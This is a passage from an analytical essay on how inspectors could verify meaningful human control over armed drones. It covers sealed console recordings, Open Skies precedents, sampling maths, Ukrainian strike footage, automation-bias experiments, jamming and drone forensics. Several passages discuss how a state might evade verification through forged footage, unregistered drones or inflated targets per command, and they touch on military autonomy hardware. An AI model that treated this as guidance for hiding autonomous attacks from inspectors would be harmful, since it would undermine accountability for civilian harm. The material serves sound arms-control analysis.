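Better hardware exists, at least on the ground. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, runs cameras inside plants that the inspected states operate. The cameras have tamper-evident housings, three layers of cryptographic protection, and an active mechanism that guards the image sensor and the keys. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Jang's *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes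 a similar approach for ordinary cameras, which protects the data from the sensor to the signed file so that nobody can insert another picture in between.

A camera above the operator's hands could follow the IAEA's model, since it would stay in one room that inspectors could visit. A camera on a drone has to survive flight and combat, and the drone may not come back.

None of this detects tampering in front of the lens, such as a photograph of the scene placed before the camera. Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing several cameras so that each has another in view. They also propose shining light into the scene in a pattern that only the inspector can predict, then checking that the pattern appears in the video. (A clock on the wall is of limited use because its owner can set it to any time.) They built a mock-up with four colours of LED and a safeguards camera, but had not yet automated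 the check. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes room lighting that switches between two mixtures of colours at 15 frames a second. People can't see the change, but ordinary cameras record it, and its absence can reveal that someone filmed the scene elsewhere.

At a drone console, the glass box could control such a lamp and generate its pattern at random. This would link the footage of the operator's hands to that room and that minute. The lamp could not help verify the video from the drone, because it could not light a road several kilometres below. To check that video, the inspector would have to compare the terrain with satellite images, the shadows with the time of day, and the movement of the picture with the drone's flight log. Faking all of these consistently is harder than faking one, but no one has tested how hard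 it would be for a state's own laboratories.

### How Open Skies made rivals trust each other's cameras

Rival armed forces have already accepted sensor data under a treaty. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. *Open Skies in Turbulence* (Spitzer, 2023) counts 739 flights between August 2002 and the end of 2010, most of them by NATO countries over Russia and Ukraine or by Russia over NATO countries.

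The treaty text reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) sets rules for the pictures from before take-off until the last copy. Members may use only sensors that all members can buy, and photographs may show details no finer than 30 centimetres. Every member may take part in certifying the sensors, and no type of aircraft may fly missions before certification. Covers that open only from outside the aircraft block the cameras on the way to and from the observed country. During the flight, the observed country may post a monitor at each sensor control station, and the crew may not transmit the data.

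After landing, both sides watch the film being sealed in a container. The side that develops it must let up to two officials from the other side observe the unsealing, processing and copying. If the aircraft made two original negatives, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses which one to keep. Other members can then request copies. According to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, this joint recording and processing gives the images a high degree of authenticity.

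The closest parallel to a drone attack is a flight where the observed country supplies the aircraft and cameras, as the treaty allows. The evidence then comes from the observed country's own equipment, so the observing country is allowed to inspect the sensors beforehand and seat its own people at the sensor stations.

A treaty on human control could copy the certification, with experts from every member testing the glass box and the console camera. It could also copy the duplicate originals by having the console make two recordings and keeping one at the base under the treaty organisation's seal. This would make it harder for the state to claim that the recording was lost. The treaty could not copy the mixed crews, because no armed force would let a rival's officer sit beside its drone operator in wartime. Inspectors would have to rely on the hardware instead of a witness.

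Open Skies also shows that agreeing on inspection equipment can take years. Spitzer reports that members spent four years on discussions and practical tests, from 2006 to 2010, before they accepted commercial digital cameras, mainly because of Russian reservations. Russia's own digital equipment later went through about 300 flight and ground tests over three years before 64 experts from 22 countries attended its certification, according to DefenseMirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. Unrelated disputes can also delay the work. The treaty's commission decides by consensus, and a dispute between Turkey and Greece over Cyprus's application to join kept it from holding regular decision-making sessions from January to October 2011.

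The treaty's two largest members left, the United States in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States complained that Russia had refused or restricted flights. The problem was access to territory, and the procedures for authenticating the pictures continued to work. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the remaining members can no longer fly over either country.

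### How many records to examine

Even if inspectors trust the records, they must decide how many to check. Suppose a share *f* of the recorded attacks broke the rule, and the inspectors pick *n* records at random. Each pick has a 1 − *f* chance of being an attack that followed the rule. The chance that all of them followed it is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

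An inspector may also see a violation and not recognise it. If the chance of recognising one is *d*, *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *d*. The table gives the number of records inspectors must examine for a 95% chance of catching at least one violation.

| Share of attacks that broke the rule | Examiner recognises every violation | Examiner recognises 80% | Examiner recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
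| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

The number of records needed is roughly 3 divided by *f* × *d*. The total number of attacks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 records work about as well for a force that made 100,000 attacks as for one that made 10,000. For small forces, the formula overestimates the sample needed. If a state made only 200 attacks and two were illegal, inspectors would need 155 records, which is still most of the state's footage.

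The time needed to watch the records is manageable. At ten minutes each, 299 records take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500. Exposure is the greater problem, because the state would be showing foreigners thousands of clips from its best cameras. If a forgery is so good that no examiner can recognise it, *d* is zero, and even opening every record would not reveal it.

Examiners would also make honest mistakes. If they wrongly flagged one lawful attack in a hundred, and 0.1% of attacks were illegal, they would raise about 30 false alarms and find about three real violations among 2,995 records. Each flagged record would need a closer second look before anyone made an accusation.

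Random checks are good at exposing repeated violations but poor at finding a single incident. If one of 10,000 attacks was illegal, opening 300 records at random gives a 3% chance of finding it. Altmann's provision for challenges is therefore important, as are the warning signs Altmann lists: a reaction on the battlefield that seems too fast for a human, or a swarm splitting into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

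Inspectors can check far fewer records if they have good hints about where to look for illegal attacks. Suppose that ten of 10,000 attacks were illegal, and that all ten were among 50 made under heavy jamming. Inspectors sampling at random from the whole list would need to check about 2,600 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one illegal attack. If they suspected the attacks made under jamming and sampled only from those, 12 records would be enough.

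### Attacks that leave no record

These figures cover only recorded attacks. If a drone has no glass box, inspectors have no records from it to sample, and an armed force that wanted to use an autonomous weapon secretly would have a strong reason to keep it off the register.

Registration is still useful because it makes an unregistered drone a violation in itself. If inspectors find an armed drone at a base and it has neither a register entry nor a glass box, they don't have to prove what its software can do, which is the main difficulty in inspecting autonomy. This works best for large drones that operate from airfields. It works less well for small ones, because a unit can use up many in a day and assemble replacements in a workshop near the front.

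For registered weapons, the scheme can expose gaps in the records quite well. Gubrud and Altmann would have the glass box on the weapon detect a missile launch or gunfire independently, through a signal from the weapon, or both. Independent detection is more valuable because the weapon's software is itself under suspicion. If the drone's box recorded a firing with no matching command from a console, that firing would need to be explained.

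Some ordinary bookkeeping, which their proposal does not mention, would also help. Each glass box could number its identifiers and include in each one the hash of the one before. If identifier 418 were missing, the numbers would skip from 417 to 419, and 419 would contain the hash of an identifier the inspectors had never received. Inspectors could also compare the launch records with missile stocks. If a base received 500 missiles and has 380 left, the glass boxes on its drones should show about 120 launches, after allowing for losses and transfers.

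But inspectors have to be able to enter the base. Altmann wants states to accept inspections of bases and observation of manoeuvres, preferably by the treaty organisation, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does, or otherwise by other states. European states have inspected one another under the Vienna Document. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, writes that Russia stopped implementing these inspections in January 2022, citing COVID-19, and that EU and NATO members have since ruled out military inspections in Russia and Belarus.

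Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty, and even with good funding they can't always establish that a state's declarations are complete. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. According to a 2026 statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the broader conclusion still covers 75 states, and evaluations are under way for 63.

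The IAEA sometimes finds what a state left out. In Iran it found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations, to which it gained access in 2019 and 2020, as its director general told the agency's board. Inspectors can collect traces of uranium long afterwards, but they could not tell from a crater whether an attack was autonomous.

But a crater does show that an attack took place, so inspectors can check whether known attacks appear in the list of identifiers. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. Suppose outsiders have documented 200 strikes by a state's drones without its help, and the treaty organisation finds an identifier for every one. By the same formula as before, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the state's drone strikes went unrecorded. That holds only if the 200 are typical of all the strikes. They may not be, because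 people film attacks on towns and main roads, but few witnesses see what happens at sea or on an empty stretch of the front, where an armed force would be most likely to try out an unregistered weapon.

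## Can a recording show that human control was meaningful?

An authentic record can show an inspector that somebody gave the command to attack, but it is much harder to tell from the record whether that person had made up their own mind. Armed forces already hold huge amounts of drone video, though they collect it for other purposes.

### What armed forces already film

Ukraine has the largest documented collection. Its drone units log their strikes in DELTA, a military network built around a shared digital map. In June 2026 they logged 200,218 confirmed hits, almost twice January's 105,798, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). The count covers people, vehicles, weapons, shelters and Russian drones that Ukrainian drones shot down. DELTA also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, in which the AI platform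 Avengers automatically detects enemy objects.

Units have an incentive to send in their footage. Under the ePoints programme, they earn points for every verified strike and can spend them in an online shop on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment, according to the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*. About 95% of drone units have joined, and in 2026 units ordered more than 181,000 items worth 14 billion hryvnias, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026).

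Ukraine pays for hits, so a fund under its Ministry of Digital Transformation verifies each result on video, according to the defence ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026). In November 2026, Ukrainian combat reports and intelligence put Russian personnel losses at more than 68,000, and video supported just over 51,000 of them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*. The remaining quarter may well be real losses, since artillery and infantry film less of what they do.

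The website of the President of Ukraine names two uses for recordings of drone strikes: verifying hits and running the bonus system. A video of a drone flying into a lorry can confirm the hit without showing whether a pilot or a program chose the lorry. Published clips reveal even less about that decision. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Hits Russian Long-Range Drone Launchers in Pre-Emptive Attack* describes a 90-second compilation that consists mostly of the drones' last moments before impact, followed by reconnaissance drones' pictures of the fires. The compilation documents most but not all of the hits that the Ukrainian drone force claimed.

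Ukraine's experience answers the objection that sealed records would be impractical to make and store. Ten minutes of video for each hit in June, at the quality assumed earlier for sealed records, would take up about 30 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard disks. Units at war will evidently film and upload on this scale if they get something in return. Footage of operators' hands at the console would not earn them drones, as footage of hits does, so a treaty would need some other incentive.

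### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone crew fired a missile at a Toyota in a Kabul courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People, not software, decided to fire. Operators had followed the car for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and reporters from The New York Times found that the containers he had loaded into the car held water.

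Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike with access to the video, which showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time unless a viewer was looking for one. The footage showed what the crew could have seen, but not why they missed the child or why they mistook a day of ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. Said's team had to interview 29 people to explain the mistake, which he attributed to confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of the law.

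An inspector with a sealed record would be in a weaker position than Said, who could order people to talk. Gubrud and Altmann do not mention radio or voice traffic among the things a sealed record should contain, though much of the failure in Kabul occurred in those conversations. Recording them would take up little storage space, but the recordings would reveal intelligence sources, and states would probably resist handing them over more than they would the video.

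Hindsight is also a problem. Anyone who watches the Kabul footage today knows that there were children in the courtyard. An examiner judging whether an operator paid attention should ideally watch the recording only up to the attack command, without knowing what the missile hit.

### Signs an inspector could measure

Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, that whoever presses the button to attack must do so with "cognitive clarity or awareness". A person in a closed room who presses it whenever a light bulb comes on would fail this test. Inspectors can't measure awareness, but they can look for the conditions it depends on: time to decide, information that software has not already filtered, a real option to refuse, and few enough attacks for the operator to think about each one.

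Road-safety researchers have tried to measure meaningful human control in partly automated cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) turns the properties of meaningful control into measures of drivers' behaviour and compares these with how much control the drivers felt they had. It warns that if a system hands over control explicitly but rarely, drivers may disengage until it prompts them. This warning applies directly to operators at a drone console.

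**Time to decide.** An engagement record can show fairly well how long the operator had to decide. The obvious measure is the time from the target's first appearance on the screen to the attack command. But the record of the invented attack on the rocket launcher begins only 15 seconds before the operator selects the launcher. An inspector would see the nine and a half minutes that followed, but not how long the operator had studied the vehicle beforehand. The recording should therefore start when the target first appears.

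Even a bare list of approval times would be valuable. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers using AI-assisted targeting systems approved targets after as little as twenty seconds, which they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports of such hurried decisions with Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests human targets, were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. Console logs could settle how long the officers took, but outsiders don't have them.

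A short interval is a warning sign, but a long one is little evidence of meaningful control, since the crew in Kabul had eight hours. It would be more revealing to measure the time from the last important change on the screen, such as the arrival of a child, to the command. Roff and Moyes have a similar requirement, that a person act while the information about the situation is still relevant. Software could calculate the interval, but a person would have to decide which changes were important.

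Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of the raw data. Taken literally, this would rule out most modern sensors, because a computer processes the picture from a thermal camera before anyone sees it. A more workable rule would let software improve the picture but require the operator to look at it without the software's labels before attacking.

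A recording of the screen would show any boxes and labels that the software drew, and whether the operator switched them off, zoomed in or checked a second camera. The number of seconds the operator viewed the target without labels is a possible sign of meaningful control. It is harder to discover what the software left out. If it marked four vehicles as threats and ignored the ambulance between them, the inspector needs the original camera feed as well as the screen recording. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the opposite error, in which an AI system wrongly lists a civilian aircraft as a threat and a fighter pilot supervising several drones overlooks the mistake in the rush.

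The record of a single attack shows that the operator approved it, but cannot show that the operator was free to refuse. To judge this, inspectors would need to know how often operators reject targets, and the proposed scheme seals records only of attacks. Consoles would also have to log every target that the software proposed and the operator rejected.

An inspector still cannot interpret the rejection rate without knowing how often the targeting software is wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of its proposals, an attentive operator who sees 500 of them should reject about ten, so no rejections would be suspicious. But if it is wrong once in 10,000 proposals, an operator who never rejects any may be doing the job well. A state could also easily manipulate the rate by telling its operators to reject a harmless proposal now and then.

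Planted errors avoid this problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends them for staff who approve the actions of AI agents. Testers slip in proposals that are materially wrong, see whether the reviewer catches them, and block the action before it can do harm. Drone crews could take the same test on their ordinary consoles during exercises, for example with a bus marked as a rocket launcher. If crews rejected all of 59 planted targets, inspectors could be 95% confident that crews would wrongly approve fewer than 5% of such targets. This assumes that the crews tested are typical and don't know they are being tested. Planting false targets in combat would be reckless, because a crew might think a real bus or a real launcher was part of a test.

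Operators must also be able to refuse an attack without being penalized, and no console records whether they can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that people who oversee automated decisions need to be able to overrule them without damaging their careers when their employer measures them by volume. Ukraine's points system measures volume. It rewards verified strikes, so a crew earns nothing for calling off a doubtful attack. This doesn't show that Ukrainian crews attack recklessly, and wasting a drone also hurts the unit. But an inspector would learn more about whether crews are free to refuse from the rules for bonuses and promotion than from footage.

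The number of attacks per operator is the easiest sign to collect, because the treaty organisation can count the use-of-force identifiers from each console without seeing any video. If a console issues 30 attack commands in an hour, an operator working alone has an average of two minutes for each attack. The identity codes in the full record would show whether several operators were sharing the console.

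A state could make its number of commands per hour look better by attacking more targets with each command. An operator who sends 20 drones against 20 vehicles with one click has made at most 20 decisions, and possibly only one. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that international law does not specify in practical terms how many targets, over what area and for how long, can count as one attack. Inspectors would therefore have to count targets per command as well as commands per hour.

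### People who follow bad advice

A film of the operator's hands is supposed to show that a human made the decision. Several experiments have tested how independently people in that position make decisions.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a picture that partly or wholly hid its identifying features. They then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had already been extensively tested.

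People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. That figure includes good changes as well as bad ones, so it shows how often advice influenced people, not how often they trusted it wrongly. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those who knew a little and 16% among those who knew the most. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make things worse by making drone operators more likely to follow an AI's advice.

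Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. This is encouraging for armed forces that train their officers well, but a 12-minute survey does not reproduce the conditions of a night shift in a war.

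Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. They say that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 520 trials before any were excluded, and they count 516. Their count therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

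*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After answering, they heard whether a robot agreed, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had read a warning that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

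When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and in 67.3% of cases in an online version with 423. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

The most likely reason these people gave way so much more often than the cadets is that they had nothing to check. The cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the machine's confident answer. They could look at the returned picture for as long as they liked, but it no longer contained the information they needed. The time an operator takes to approve is therefore weaker evidence of control, and access to an unlabelled picture is more important, because the operator needs something to check the software against.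 Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task did not imitate real targeting procedures and that future studies should include people with military expertise.

Human advisers may be just as persuasive as machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 48.8% of those with a robot changed their choice, as did 47.6% of those with a human. Almost all of those who changed did so again when the assistant recommended the opposite. Every cadet received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Still, replacing the software with a human analyst would not guarantee that the person at the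 console thinks independently.

In all these experiments, a camera above the participant's hands would have filmed a person making a choice. The researchers could detect the machine's influence only because they had asked for an answer before giving any advice. A drone console could do the same. The operator would mark the object as a launcher, a civilian vehicle or unclear before seeing the software's label, and both answers would go into the sealed record. Inspectors could count how often operators changed their minds to agree with the software, and how often they were wrong to do so. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that deliberating before seeing the advice might reduce overtrust, so this step might improve the decisions as well as document them. It would add a few seconds per target, and it would be impractical if the software had found the vehicle and had to point it out to the operator.

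### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between an attack drone and its operator during the final approach, so developers have built software that keeps following a target after the operator has picked it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has advertised a module that does this for roughly the last 500 metres, and the software maker Auterion has described kits that can follow a moving target from up to a kilometre away. At 72 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover 500 metres and 50 seconds to cover a kilometre.

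Suppose an operator draws a box around a lorry at 500 metres and commands the attack, and jamming cuts the link two seconds later. The console has already recorded the picture, the box and the command, so the human decision is as well documented as in any other attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place of the attack. This operator knew all three, at least roughly. Under the US directive, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, much like a homing missile.

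An operator's console can record a command that the drone never received. If the link fails two seconds before the operator presses the button, the recorded time of the command still falls before the explosion, so the attack looks properly authorised even if the drone attacked on its own. To exclude this possibility, the record must include the drone's acknowledgement of the command. Gubrud and Altmann suggest some kind of "handshaking" between the operator and the system as confirmation, though they don't discuss jamming in that context.

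The drone's settings can also replace the operator's decision. A force might program its drones to attack whatever vehicle they are tracking if they lose contact with the operator, so enemy jamming would trigger an attack. The console would then contain an image of the lorry the drone was tracking but no attack command. An inspector should treat this as an autonomous attack, even if the operator was about to press the button.

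The drone's own glass box would be of limited help. If jamming blocks the radio link, the box never receives the use-of-force identifier. A reusable drone would then return without the identifier, just as it would if no operator had given a command.

Most of what happens after the link fails is invisible. The lorry may drive behind a house, and the software may pick up a different vehicle on the other side. In 25 seconds a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 350 metres, far enough to reach a crowded market, and the operator can no longer call off the attack. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* is about software attacks, but it offers a way to score this weakness. It gives a system half marks for human override if stopping it depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and none if there is no way to stop it. A drone that usually has a link but often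 loses it near the target would get half marks under this scheme, though it deserves none for the last 500 metres under jamming.

Ukraine's practice of filming hits could fill part of the gap. A reconnaissance drone often films the target from above, and its video would let an inspector check whether the vehicle that blew up was the one in the operator's box. Sealing that video together with the console's record would let inspectors use it to assess control as well as to confirm the hit. A treaty could also limit how long a drone may continue without contact. A limit of thirty seconds would permit the 500-metre approach in this example but not the full kilometre. The limit would be arbitrary, but inspectors could check compliance whenever they had the times of last contact and impact.

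### Is a recorded command enough?

Critics usually underrate the case for accepting a recorded command as proof of meaningful control. A ban on autonomous weapons is meant to prevent weapons from choosing their own targets, and the command shows that the weapon did not do so. It also identifies someone who is answerable for the attack. People made terrible targeting mistakes before there was software to defer to, and a treaty on human control cannot require people to be right. By this standard, the Kabul strike complied with a requirement for human control, and other law has to deal with its failures. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the idea of meaningful control with one of command, partly on the grounds that close control is in tension with the benefits of autonomy.

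Critics reply that a command can become a formality. *Signals in the Noise* cites Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who warn that the "human in the loop" may become a rubber stamp, pressing a confirmation button with little idea of what the system is doing. Roff and Moyes also argue that a general order from higher up is not enough. They want human legal judgement on each attack, at the tactical level, and would require a new order before a weapon moves from one attack to the next. The experiments support the critics' concern about individual decisions, especially where operators cannot check the software's output. The Kabul case also weakens the argument from accountability. The Pentagon knew who was involved, but announced in December 2021 that it would punish none of them.

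The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. If a treaty requires only that an accountable human select each target and order each attack, a sealed record with an acknowledged command is good evidence of compliance for a single strike. If the treaty also requires the decision to be meaningful, no single recording can prove that it was. Inspectors would need approval times and rejection rates from thousands of decisions, and the results of planted tests. Much of that evidence concerns attacks that never took place, which the sealed-record scheme doesn't yet cover.

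## What can outsiders find out without the state's records?

All the evidence described so far comes from the state under inspection, which has to make the records and agree to hand them over. A state outside the treaty would do neither, so outsiders would depend on what they could observe from across the front line, intercept, or recover from impact sites.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, thinks outsiders could still learn a good deal without the state's records. Arms control usually focuses on production and acquisition, which works for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because they need special materials, equipment and skills. But a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Kallenborn would therefore assess how a weapon behaves in combat and have other states punish misuse.

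Much of what outsiders can find out depends on drone forensics, the examination of a recovered drone's parts, software and stored data. The essay draws on Kallenborn and Plichta's *Sherlock Drone*, a *RUSI Journal* article that presents drone forensics as an emerging method for police as well as armed forces. The war in Ukraine has left many drones to examine, since each side has fielded more than a million and loses them constantly.

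### Too fast or too many

Suppose a lorry pulls out of a barn and a circling drone starts to dive 0.3 seconds later. No operator could see the lorry, recognise it and send a command that quickly. Kallenborn expects that suitable sensors could detect such reactions, and the side under attack might have the radar or video to time them.

A single fast reaction is weak evidence that a drone chose its own target, because the operator may have picked the lorry before it drove into the barn, or may have ordered an attack on the barn just as the lorry left. Quick turns while homing in on a chosen target aren't evidence of this either, since any guided missile makes them. Fast reactions across dozens of attacks would be much harder to explain. Slow reactions don't show that a person chose the target, because a force could build a five-second pause into its software and still have a weapon that jamming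 can't stop.

The other sign that outsiders can observe is the number of drones. Kallenborn doubts that people could steer hundreds of drones individually. Altmann would count the independent groups within a swarm, but does not say how many groups one person can handle, so any estimate has to assume a number.

In a hypothetical attack, 240 drones cross the front in 48 groups of five, and each group turns and climbs separately. The number of operators needed is 48 divided by the number of groups each operator can steer, rounded up. Intelligence suggests that the unit has ten operators on duty.

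| Groups one operator can steer | Operators needed for all 48 groups | Operators needed for 6 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 |

If each operator can manage two groups, the attack needs 24 operators and the unit has only ten, which is a good reason for suspicion, but if each can manage eight, it needs only six and the unit has enough. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumed number of groups per operator, and better console software keeps raising the number one person can manage.

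Pre-programmed routes are a bigger problem for the estimate. The night before, a planner could load each group with its own route and the coordinates of an electricity substation. All 48 groups would then weave separately without an operator, even though a person had chosen every target. Kallenborn concedes this and notes that arms controllers have shown little concern about drones that merely follow a GPS route.

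Observers should therefore count only the groups that respond to something the planner could not have foreseen. If 42 groups fly on to fixed sites and six turn towards lorries that have just left a depot, only those six need an operator. If each operator handles two groups, that takes three of the ten people available. Even those six could be turning because they are programmed to avoid air-defence radar, with the lorries on the new course by chance.

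An autopilot can do the steering and leave the operator only the decision to attack, so the timing of attacks is a better test of human control than the number of drones in the air. If choosing a moving target takes 30 seconds, ten operators can choose at most 40 targets in two minutes. They could not choose the targets for 48 separate attacks on moving vehicles in that time.

### What a wreck contains

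Recovered drones may hold flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video. A log is the most direct evidence an outsider can get, because it may show the drone starting its attack without receiving a command. But a drone that has lost its link may be finishing an attack that an operator ordered, so the log has to cover the period before the link failed. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* says examiners must be able to analyse the remote controller and the mobile device as well as the drone, but an enemy's recovery team will usually have only the drone.

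If a drone seems unable to receive remote input, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. This inability rules out a command during the flight but not an earlier one, since a drone sent to fixed coordinates needs no receiver. Examiners would also have to rule out that the explosion destroyed a receiver, and look for the spool of a fibre-optic control cable.

Finding a receiver on a drone establishes even less about whether a person controlled it. Ukrainian military intelligence says the V2U, a Russian attack drone used on the Sumy front, can search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But the drone also carries a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Someone could have connected to it over the phone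 network, and the modem doesn't show whether anyone did.

The V2U also contains a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for running AI software. Kallenborn thinks that finding such a chip is inconclusive, but that its absence strongly suggests a drone could not attack autonomously. As an example with invented figures, investigators might initially put the probability that a drone attacked on its own at 10%. If 95% of drones that do so carry an AI chip, as do 60% of drones that attack on an operator's command, finding a chip would raise that probability to only about 15%, while finding none would lower it to about 1.4%.

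The 60% stands for several innocent uses. The V2U has a single GPS module and probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, which takes a fast computer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian software that handles navigation and the last stretch of the approach to a target. When Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported that by November Russia was using the module in several types of strike weapon. Outsiders can infer less from finding the chip as it becomes more common.

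The absence of image recognition is also weaker evidence than Kallenborn suggests, at least for weapons that target radars. The Israeli Harpy dates from the 1980s. According to Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case, it can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar that switches on. It doesn't need image recognition to do this. Russia has begun fitting radar-detecting seekers to its Geran-2 drones, according to the same Ukrainian intelligence notice that described the missile.

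Kallenborn notes that a sophisticated military drone may destroy its own electronics or encrypt its data. For common commercial drones, examiners can often obtain a reference copy of the normal software and components to help identify changes. No such copy is publicly available for military drones, so examiners must first work out what the normal software and components are. A state that expected its drones to be examined would take all these precautions, so the method will work best against careless offenders.

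The recovered wreckage is also biased, because the best-preserved wrecks come from drones that crashed or were shot down before they attacked. Outsiders can use these wrecks to learn what the type can do, but only fragments remain of the drone that hit the target.

### Intercepted orders and published doctrine

An intercepted order to release drones in autonomous attack mode would be powerful evidence if it was genuine and clearly worded. But "autonomous" in a radio message might refer only to navigation, and the unit might never have carried out the order. A treaty organisation would also have to get the intercept from a government, probably one hostile to the accused state, and that government might refuse to explain how it obtained the message.

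Doctrine, training and official statements help outsiders judge only whether an accusation is plausible, and they reveal little about what a particular drone did. A government's statements can also conflict. Russia has declared itself committed to human control over autonomous weapons, but *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence* (Nadibaidze, 2022) quotes the country's defence minister announcing in 2021 the production of combat robots "capable of fighting on their own".

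### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's Tripoli government, with Turkish support, launched an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's troops. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes at its target, as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

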